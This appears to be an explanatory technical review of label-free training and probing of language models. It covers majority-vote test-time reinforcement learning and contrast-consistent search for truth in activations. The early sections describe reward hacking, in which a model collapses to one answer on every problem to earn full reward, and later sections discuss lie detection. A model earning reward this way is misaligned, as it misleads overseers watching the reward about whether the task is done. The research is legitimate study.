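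The 92% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 13% of the model's responses were correct. Giving every response a reward of 0 would therefore have been correct about 87% of the time. The few wrong rewards also do the most harm, because they encourage a wrong answer and discourage the correct one.

### How agreement reinforces itself

A language model computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, write out how one round of training changes these scores for a single question. If the leading answer gets a share f of the votes and another answer a gets a share pₐ, the changes are proportional to

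leading answer: f(1 − f)

any other answer: −pₐ f.

Neither formula depends on which answer is correct. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the correct one 35% and another wrong answer 25%. If the votes match these probabilities, the scores change by 0.24, −0.14 and −0.10 times the step size. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training, the probabilities become 49%, 29% and 22% after one step and 58%, 24% and 18% after two.

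Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for giving the most common sampled answer to a question and 0 for any other answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states that as training maximises this reward, the probability of the model's most probable answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up giving it every time and earning full reward. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

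This proposition concerns one question at a time, but a model can also collapse across questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its responses all agree, so it earns the maximum reward. More generally, a model earns the maximum if it always gives the same answer to the same question. Many different sets of answers meet this condition, so which one the model learns depends on its starting point and on which set training reaches most easily.

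### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same kind of reward, but on large collections of problems separate from the test problems. In each step, the model gave 32 responses to each of 16 problems. The researchers then measured its average accuracy on three sets of contest problems.

Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with all three training collections. With MATH and older AIME problems, the peak matched that of training with true answers. With DAPO, a collection of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with true answers kept improving it gradually. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the collection.

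The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so someone watching only the reward would have thought training had suddenly improved. After the collapse, the model produced essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

The model did not collapse this way when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it on the same problems. For nearly every problem, its responses converged on a single answer, but that answer differed between problems, and accuracy stayed high. The researchers suspect that once all the responses to a small set of problems agree, the model has nothing left to learn from. In a large collection, there are always more problems on which the responses disagree, and the model can remove all the disagreement at once by giving the same answer to every problem.

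*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares several rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. All of them amplify the model's existing preferences and eventually led to collapse, regardless of the training settings. The paper still recommends them for short training on a test set, where they can bring out what the model already knows.

### Which models improve?

Zuo and colleagues reported gains for almost every model they tried. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found far fewer in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions about mathematics, science or graph puzzles, and tested them on other questions. For training, they used only questions the model had answered correctly between 1 and 15 times in 16 tries.

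Majority-vote training gave a lasting improvement only for Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, and only on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve in mathematics, although it gained 17.7 points on MATH-500 in Zuo and colleagues' experiments. The results may differ because Zuo and colleagues tested the model on the questions it had trained on.

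Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues attribute these differences to what each model learned earlier. To test this, they trained a Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text (a token is a word or part of a word), then on 43,500 problems with the full reasoning written out. Majority-vote training then improved its accuracy on new questions, but not when the 43,500 examples showed only the final solutions. The researchers think the reasoning examples help because they teach the model to write steps that support its answer. Before this training, many of Llama's correct answers came after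 reasoning that did not justify them, which suggests memorisation.

### Random rewards can also raise accuracy

If earlier training matters this much, the reward may contribute little. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by rewarding models at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on true answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. Even rewarding wrong majority answers improved the Qwen model.

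One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. It finds that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's responses are. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and training settings.

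Another possibility is that the untrained model's score understates its ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests this for Qwen's base models, and some of Zuo and colleagues' results are consistent with it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical skill. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average response to them had shrunk from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the gain may have come from finishing answers that used to be cut off.

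Random rewards can bring out abilities in other models too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results depended strongly on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's explanation is that the instruction prompts useful behaviour, which some random updates then happen to reinforce.

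Qwen also became more accurate when trained with random rewards, so a rise in accuracy after majority-vote training doesn't show that agreement supplied information about which answers were right. A fair test would be to train a second copy of the same model with random rewards for the same number of steps, then compare the two copies on questions written after the model's training data was collected. The questions need to be that recent because Qwen's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

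### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Comparing training updates is another way to separate agreement from luck. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) used the same set of responses to calculate the direction in which majority-vote, true-label and random rewards would each move a model's parameters. In all five Qwen and Llama models tested, the cosine similarity between the majority-vote and true-label directions was 1 within the margin of error, after a correction for sampling noise. For the random reward, the similarity was close to 0. The majority vote therefore carries information about correctness, even in Llama models.

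Their explanation is that training adds up the updates from many questions. Let v₁ to v_B be the updates from B questions, s their typical length and ρ the average alignment between pairs of them, where 0 means no shared direction. Then

‖v₁ + … + v_B‖² = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

For Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ was about 0.022 for updates from true labels on questions where the majority was right. At that value, the sum of 256 updates of length 1 has a length of about 41, compared with 16 if ρ were 0. The errors from wrong votes had almost no shared direction, so most of them cancelled out, while the useful parts of the updates reinforced each other. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them.

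The errors cancel only if they differ from question to question. Wilson and colleagues showed this by reversing some of the true rewards. Reversing 20% at random left the direction unchanged. When they instead reversed 20% by choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, the similarity fell to 0.29. At 31%, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from the truth. A misconception that affects many questions in the same way could do similar damage.

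The comparison also leaves out questions where all of the model's responses are wrong. True labels give no reason to prefer one wrong response over another, so these questions have no true-label direction to compare with. The vote may still reward one of the wrong answers.

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward and tested it on MATH-500. The results differed even though the directions were nearly identical.

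| Accuracy gain on MATH-500 (points) | Majority-vote rewards | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Vote over 64 responses | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Majority-vote training mostly made single responses match the answers a majority vote would already have produced. Errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than expected by chance. The training ran for only 20 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall after 400 or more, so these results don't explain that later collapse.

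### Predicting which answer will win

Even when errors cancel across a batch, individual questions can get stuck on a wrong answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as it trained on MATH-500. On problems the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes held early in training, but almost none in the final third. Once the winning answer to a problem had switched from correct to wrong, it rarely switched back.

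Hwang and colleagues found that chance decides many of these contests early, when two answers are nearly tied and a few lucky samples can put either one ahead. In their simplest case, each answer's score changes independently of the others. If ζ is the initial gap between the scores of the two leading answers, η is the step size and σ measures the randomness of the votes, the second answer eventually wins with probability

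P(Z > ζ / (σ√η)),

where Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. If the gap equals σ√η, the second answer wins about 16% of the time. With a step size a quarter as large, it wins about 2% of the time. Smaller steps therefore favour whichever answer starts ahead, even if it is wrong.

In a real network, an update that lowers one answer's score also shifts the scores of the others. The simple formula fits the results only if the step size is set to 12 to 40 times its actual value. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured these shifts before training and used them to simulate the training.

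The predictions were tested on 500 ten-option questions for each of three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each run trained a model on one question until an option reached 95% probability. The simulations had Brier scores of 0.117 to 0.159. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. A statistical model that used only the starting probabilities, and was fitted to the actual outcomes, scored 0.057 to 0.084 worse than the simulations.

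Training on many questions at once made the outcomes less certain. When one model trained on 64 questions together, the answer that started ahead won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the model trained on each question separately. The simulation had predicted 67% for the 64-question case.

The models in these tests chose a letter without writing any reasoning, so the method may not work as well for long solutions. It also predicts only which answer will win, not whether that answer is right. But developers could use it to find questions that are still undecided, where a few labels might change the outcome.

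### Safeguards against wrong majorities

Some safeguards use no outside information. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO problems on which the original model's responses agreed most. Training on these stayed stable for three passes and did about as well as training on the whole collection with true answers. They also tried taking all pseudo-labels from the original model and never updating them. This prevents the model from earning full reward by giving the same answer to everything, but wrong pseudo-labels are never corrected. Fixed labels performed about as well as updated ones in their tests, although Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels captured much less of the true-label update.

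Other methods change how votes become rewards. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that very common answers are usually right and rare ones usually wrong, so most misleading rewards come from moderately common answers. It recommends using these answers as little as possible. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if a strong majority supports it, and also marks some answers as wrong, which narrows the search without choosing a correct answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers, because a majority vote discards everything except the winner.

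Zhang and colleagues examine the reasoning as well as the answer by checking, after each step, which of the sampled answers the model finds most probable. In correct responses, this is usually the response's final answer, while in wrong ones it tends to keep changing until late. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model favoured the response's final answer at an average of 82% of steps in correct responses and 24% in wrong ones. Rewarding steady reasoning made training more stable than majority voting did, but final accuracy was similar. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.4%, compared with 78.2% for majority-vote training.

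None of these safeguards can reliably catch a wrong answer that the model gives confidently and consistently. In Ding's tests, nearly half of GPT-4.1's large-majority answers on GPQA were wrong, and a stricter threshold would still let many of them through. A model's reasoning may also move steadily towards a firm misconception.

Catching these errors takes outside evidence. A small set of labelled problems can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that point, but the labelled problems don't show which pseudo-labels are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks individual answers with an outside tool, such as a program that redoes a calculation, so an answer that passes the check can beat a more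 popular one. Such a tool can find an arithmetic mistake that every response shares, but if every response misreads the problem in the same way, the program may confirm the wrong calculation.

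## How does contrast-consistent search look for truth inside a language model?

If all of a model's sampled answers repeat the same misconception, voting over them can't correct it. The model's activations may still contain the right information, as with the hidden tampering in the diamond story. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to look for it without using labels or the model's own answers. Most later research on label-free probes builds on or criticises CCS.

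The method assumes that keeping track of truth helps a language model make predictions, because true text tends to be followed by more true text. Truth also obeys negation consistency, which means that the answer to a clear-cut question is either "yes" or "no", but not both. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of the activations to be consistent in this way, so a search for a consistent feature would probably find truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) later proved that other features can satisfy this condition just as well.

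### From a question to two scores

CCS needs a set of yes/no questions but not their answers. It writes each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two statements, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair. For a film review, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". CCS runs the model on each statement and records the activation at the last token, usually in the last layer, without changing the model.

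The two activations in a pair differ partly because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and partly because one is true and the other false. The ending is a problem, because a probe that only detects the word "Yes" would be perfectly consistent and confident, and would answer "yes" to every question. CCS therefore subtracts each group's average activation:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

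Here φ(x) is the activation for statement x, μ⁺ is the average activation for statements that end in "Yes", and μ⁻ is the average for those that end in "No".

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No", and the second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The cat question gives (5, 1) and (−5, −1), while "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" gives (5, −1) and (−5, 1). If half of the correct answers are "yes", the group averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting them leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the cat question and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for the sum, so only the number for truth still differs between the two answers. In a real model, the subtraction removes only the average effect of the ending, so some of the difference between "Yes" and "No" remains if the ending affects some questions differently from others. Researchers usually also rescale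 the activations, for instance by dividing by each group's standard deviation, a step included in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). Burns and colleagues consider rescaling less essential.

A linear probe then gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that it is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The vector θ is a direction in the space of activations, and b is a single number that shifts all the results. The sigmoid function σ turns −2 into 0.12, 0 into 0.5 and 2 into 0.88.

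### Two losses and a tie

Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability of "yes", which are p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). It answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻).

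| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 | None |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

Both the consistency loss and the confidence loss are needed, because a probe can bring the first to zero by scoring everything 0.5 and the second to zero by scoring everything 0.

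Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 reverses the answer without changing the loss, so CCS can separate the statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Changing the signs of θ and b reverses the whole probe by turning every score p into 1 − p, and the loss stays the same if the scores in each pair add up to 1. If they don't quite add up to 1, the loss may change slightly, because the confidence loss rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* introduced a version that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike. With that version, a probe and its reverse always have the same loss, and the random starting values determine which one training produces.

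### How accurate are the answers?

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging reviews, identifying the topic of an article and completing a story. They used 60% of each dataset to train the probe without labels and the rest to test it. They compared the probe with calibrated zero-shot answering, which chooses the answer the model makes more probable, after shifting the threshold so that each answer is chosen half the time. They also compared it with a probe trained with labels on the same activations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

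| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Its zero-shot accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 77.6% for CCS.

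Without T5, CCS's average gain over zero-shot would be 1.9 points instead of 4. But CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts compared with 6.1 for zero-shot. The probe trained with labels was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of usable information that CCS missed.

CCS can also find information that is hard to read from a model's outputs. Burns and colleagues gave DeBERTa product reviews with the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end, so that the output at the last token should reveal little about the answer. Predictions from that output were 71.6% accurate, while CCS reached 93.7% using the activation at the same token.

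Much of this success may come from how the pairs are built. After the averages are subtracted, the two activations in a pair should differ mainly in truth, so truth should have high salience, meaning it stands out strongly from other features. A much simpler method uses neither loss and takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. It was 70.1% accurate on average.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two losses separately on five datasets, using Llama-2-7B. Accuracy was 87% to 100% with both losses, 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and only 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. Preventing the probe from scoring everything 0.5 didn't help the consistency loss much. They attribute this to directions along which activations hardly vary, where all the scores are close to 0.5 and so look trivially consistent.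 The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with more variation, which often include truth. This inductive bias towards salient features helps only when truth is one of them.

The result can also depend on the probe's random starting point. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 random starts on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. Burns and colleagues reduce this risk by training ten times and keeping the probe with the lowest loss.

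A probe can be accurate without being very consistent. A probe that gives every statement the same score has a loss of at least 0.20, which it reaches at a score of 0.4. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* measured the loss on new questions and found that it was sometimes higher than this, even for accurate probes. The probes often scored both statements in a pair as true, or both as false. Scores of 0.9 for the "yes" statement and 0.7 for the "no" statement have a loss of 0.85, but the answer is still "yes" because only the order of the scores matters.

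### New datasets and misleading prompts

If CCS had learned a quirk of one dataset, its probe should fail on others. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including some with different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. However, for each test set the researchers treated either high or low scores as "true", whichever gave higher accuracy. This weakens the evidence from transfer, because a probe that scored true statements high on one dataset and low on another would still have done well.

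"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also describes an attempt to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the relevant information was still in the activations. This held only for UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input. In the decoder, which produces the output, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

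Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused the model more than the falsehoods did. On film reviews, the prefix with false answers made irrelevant words and numbers more probable than "positive" or "negative". They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false answers, because several of those answers were numbers. But producing irrelevant text is different from knowing an answer and stating the opposite, and they did not test CCS on models that lie.

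### Where outside information enters

CCS trains without labels, but the experiments relied on outside information in several ways. Burns and colleagues balanced the datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. Balance matters because CCS subtracts averages. If every correct answer in the two-number example were "yes", the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would remove truth along with the ending. If 90% were "yes", the variance due to truth would fall from 1 to 0.36, making truth less salient. Calibrated zero-shot also benefits from balance. Zero-shot without calibration had a mean accuracy of 62.8%.

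*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that people also have to choose questions and wordings for which the two answers are clear opposites. In one dataset about causes and effects, Schouten and Bloem found that the two answers often differed in how pleasant they were, and the most contrast-consistent direction tracked pleasantness instead of truth. Small changes in wording can also matter. When *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on the last layer of GPT-J, but a probe trained with labels did not. Burns and colleagues report that a single contrast pair is sometimes enough to train a good probe, but they needed labels to choose the prompt for that experiment, which was the one with the highest zero-shot accuracy.

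Finally, someone has to decide which group of statements is true. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy for each choice and reported the higher figure. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (Scoville, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls this semi-supervised because it uses the test labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* scores CCS the same way and also reports the best layer for each benchmark.

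Choosing the better way round to read a probe uses only one bit of information, but it can raise scores considerably. Suppose some probes with random weights are partly aligned with truth, so that each is 75% accurate one way round and 25% accurate the other. Half of them start out reversed, so their average accuracy is 50%, but it rises to 75% if the scorer may reverse them. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* found that untrained random probes averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. In the most favourable cases for random probes, CCS was still clearly better, at around 95%, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

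### Using "and" to tell true from false

Burns and colleagues suggest a way to identify the true group without labels. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. Exactly one of the two is true, so "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false, regardless of which one is true. The group where CCS puts this combined statement is therefore the false group.

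This works because "and" treats true and false differently, while negation treats them alike. One false part makes the whole statement false, but one true part doesn't make it true. *CCS on compound sentences* suggests building this into the training with an extra loss:

[p(x₁ and x₂) − p(x₁) p(x₂)]².

If x₁ is true and x₂ is false, a correct probe scores x₁ as 1, x₂ as 0 and the combined statement as 0, so its extra loss is 0. The reversed probe scores them as 0, 1 and 1, so its extra loss is 1. Multiplying the scores is exact when they are 0 or 1, but for scores in between, it is exact only if the two statements are independent.

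In *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues propose a related condition that might replace the confidence loss. For any statements P and Q, exactly one of "P and Q", "P and not Q", "not P and Q" and "neither P nor Q" is true, so the probe's scores for the four should add up to 1. A probe that scores everything 0.5 would fail, because its four scores add up to 2. But a probe that could recognise combined statements might score simple ones 0.5 and combined ones 0.25, satisfying the condition without learning anything about truth.

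In a comment on that proposal, Burns worried that the open models of the time might handle "and" and "or" too poorly for a linear probe to work. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) still used conjunctions (statements joined by "and") to make CCS fully unsupervised. *CCS on compound sentences* later tested probes on a larger model, Llama 3 70B, with questions about common misconceptions. In the table, the CCS probes were trained only on simple statements, while the labelled probes were trained on the same kind of statement they were tested on.

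| Test statements | CCS (%) | Random probe (%) | Probe trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75.9 | 65.4 | 97.7 |
| Joined by "and" | 75.0 | 57.3 | 97.2 |
| Joined by "or" | 61.0 | 55.1 | 96.9 |

The labelled probes show that this model represents whether combined statements are true, which answers Burns's worry for newer models. The result for "or" may be weak because "A or B" can also mean that only one is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a similar pattern in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where truth probes trained on simple statements also worked on combined ones, but generally less well on those with "or".

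An accuracy of 75% on conjunctions would be enough to identify the true group, since there are only two options and a majority over many conjunctions can decide between them. But the random probes averaged well over 50%, which suggests that the test again used labels to call whichever group gave the higher accuracy "true". If so, the result shows that CCS separates true conjunctions from false ones, but not that it puts the true ones on the same side as true simple statements, which the proposal requires.

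The answer words are another possible guide. Scoville and colleagues first train a probe briefly to score the word "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0, then continue training without labels. With Llama-3-8B, this worked as well on reviews as choosing the direction with test labels. On legal problems described in online posts, the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, fell from 78.3 to 51.2. With Mistral-7B, it fell only from 88.1 to 87.8.

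A few labels would also show which of the probe's two directions means "true". If the probe is 71% accurate in the correct direction, one known answer identifies that direction 71% of the time, and a majority vote over 25 known answers does so about 99% of the time. People could label easy questions and then apply the probe to questions they can't answer, but this works only if the same direction means "true" for both.

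A CCS probe that separates true from false answers in one context can label them the wrong way round in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that CCS probes usually beat chance when there was no earlier conversation, but usually did worse than chance on questions related to a long one. Scoring each test with whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy would have hidden this failure, because an accuracy of 30% would have appeared as 70%.

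## Does the consistency loss single out truth?

Burns and colleagues designed CCS on the assumption that few features besides truth would be consistent across a question's two answers. Even if that is so, the loss doesn't distinguish truth from other features. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves this with two short theorems. Both allow the probe to be any function of the statements. CCS normally uses a linear probe, so what it finds in practice also depends on what a linear probe can express.

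### Any yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss

Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. For example, h could be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

Putting these scores into the two losses gives

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

where the second line holds because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss can't be negative, so no probe can do better, including one that reports the truth. CCS's answer depends on the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which here is simply h. The letter rule therefore answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?", which has 14 letters, and also to "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", which has two. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, but its scores can come close enough to make the loss as small as we like.

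### Each answer can be reversed separately

Reversing a whole probe leaves the symmetrised loss unchanged. The second theorem shows that the same is true of reversing the answer to any single question. The symmetrised confidence loss is

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}².

Start with any probe and any list of answers that we would like it to give. Where the probe already gives the desired answer, leave its scores alone. Where it doesn't, replace each of the two scores p with 1 − p. This has three effects:

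- The consistency loss was [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² and becomes [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]², which is the same.
- The four numbers in the confidence loss trade places, so the smallest of them is the same.
- The average that determines the answer changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, so the answer is reversed, unless the average was exactly 0.5.

For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs have a consistency loss and a symmetrised confidence loss of 0.01, but the first pair means "yes" and the second means "no". The original confidence loss would be 0.04 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second, but this difference has nothing to do with which answer is right.

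The theorems hold because the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on only one question. For 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers have the same loss. If the probe could be any function, knowing one answer would not help determine the other 999. In CCS, the questions are linked only because the probe must use the same direction θ and shift b for all of them.

### How much can a linear probe fit?

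*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* acknowledges that a linear probe may not be able to express the probes in the theorems, or that training may not find them. Counting dimensions shows when a linear probe can express them.

Suppose there are n contrast pairs, each activation is a list of d numbers, and the shift b is zero for now. Before the sigmoid, pair i has two raw scores, sᵢ = θ · φ̃(xᵢ⁺) for the "yes" statement and tᵢ = θ · φ̃(xᵢ⁻) for the "no" statement. The probe answers "yes" with almost no loss only when sᵢ is large and positive and tᵢ is large and negative. For "no", the signs are reversed.

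Each desired raw score is one linear equation in the d entries of θ, which makes 2n equations. If the 2n activations were linearly independent, we could always solve them. But CCS subtracts each group's mean, so the "yes" activations add up to zero, and so do the "no" activations. Whatever θ is, it follows that

s₁ + … + sₙ = 0 and t₁ + … + tₙ = 0.

If the activations have no other linear dependencies, then for any raw scores that meet these two conditions, there is a θ that produces them. Having no other dependencies requires at least 2n − 2 dimensions.

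Now choose any set of answers with k "yes" and n − k "no", including at least one of each. Let sᵢ be M/k for each "yes" question and −M/(n − k) for each "no" question, and let tᵢ = −sᵢ. The sᵢ sum to M − M = 0 and the tᵢ also sum to 0, so a suitable θ exists. As M grows, every score approaches 0 or 1 and the loss approaches zero.

Mean subtraction excludes only two sets of answers, all "yes" and all "no", because the values of sᵢ add up to zero and so can't all be positive or all negative. The shift b doesn't make these answers possible, because it moves the averages of both groups by the same amount, while answering "yes" to everything would require one average to be high and the other low. With three questions and four dimensions, for example, a linear probe can fit six of the eight possible sets of answers. If all three correct answers are "yes", the probe can't fit them.

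### From training questions to new ones

Whether this argument applies depends on how much data there is. Burns and colleagues usually trained on 600 questions with about nine prompts each, or about 5,400 pairs, which would need 10,798 dimensions. UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 dimensions and GPT-J's have 4,096, so a linear probe could not fit every set of answers. With a single prompt, the 600 pairs need 1,198 dimensions, which is within GPT-J's 4,096 but slightly more than UnifiedQA's 1,024.

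Burns and colleagues also trained probes on far fewer pairs. With 64 pairs, if the activations are in general position, 126 dimensions are enough for almost any set of answers to the training questions to have a probe with near-zero loss. Yet CCS often answered new questions well after training on so little data. The loss can't explain this, because it allowed so many other answers. The explanation must involve inductive bias, such as which features are salient in the activations and how training finds a direction.

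One such bias is weight decay, which keeps θ short during training. A short θ can't turn small differences between activations into extreme scores, so many arbitrary sets of answers are harder to fit. When *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* removed weight decay, the loss on new questions became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. The paper recommends more data or stronger regularisation (limits on the probe such as weight decay).

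In a comment on that work, Burns argued that generalising to new questions isn't essential, because CCS needs no labels and researchers can add the questions they care about to the training set. But if the training set is small compared with the number of dimensions, the loss doesn't determine the answers to those questions either.

More data eventually rules out arbitrary answers, but not other features that the model represents in a suitable form. Suppose some questions mention an animal. Both statements in a pair mention it, so a probe that detects animals gives both the same score and is inconsistent. To be consistent, a probe based on animals would have to detect whether the "yes" or "no" ending matches the topic, with high scores for "yes" on animal questions and for "no" on all others.

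If the activations had only one direction for animals and another for the ending, the four kinds of statement would form the corners of a square. The two kinds that should score high would be at opposite corners, and no straight line can separate them from the other two. A linear probe can find this feature in a large dataset only if the activations also vary with whether the two match. Truth has the same form, because a statement is true when its ending matches the correct answer. So Burns and colleagues could still be right that few features of this kind exist inside a model, but that depends on the model and isn't guaranteed by the loss.

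Good performance on one dataset also may not carry over to others. *Still no lie detector for language models* tested CCS and another method for measuring a model's beliefs and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways".

### A simpler method does almost as well

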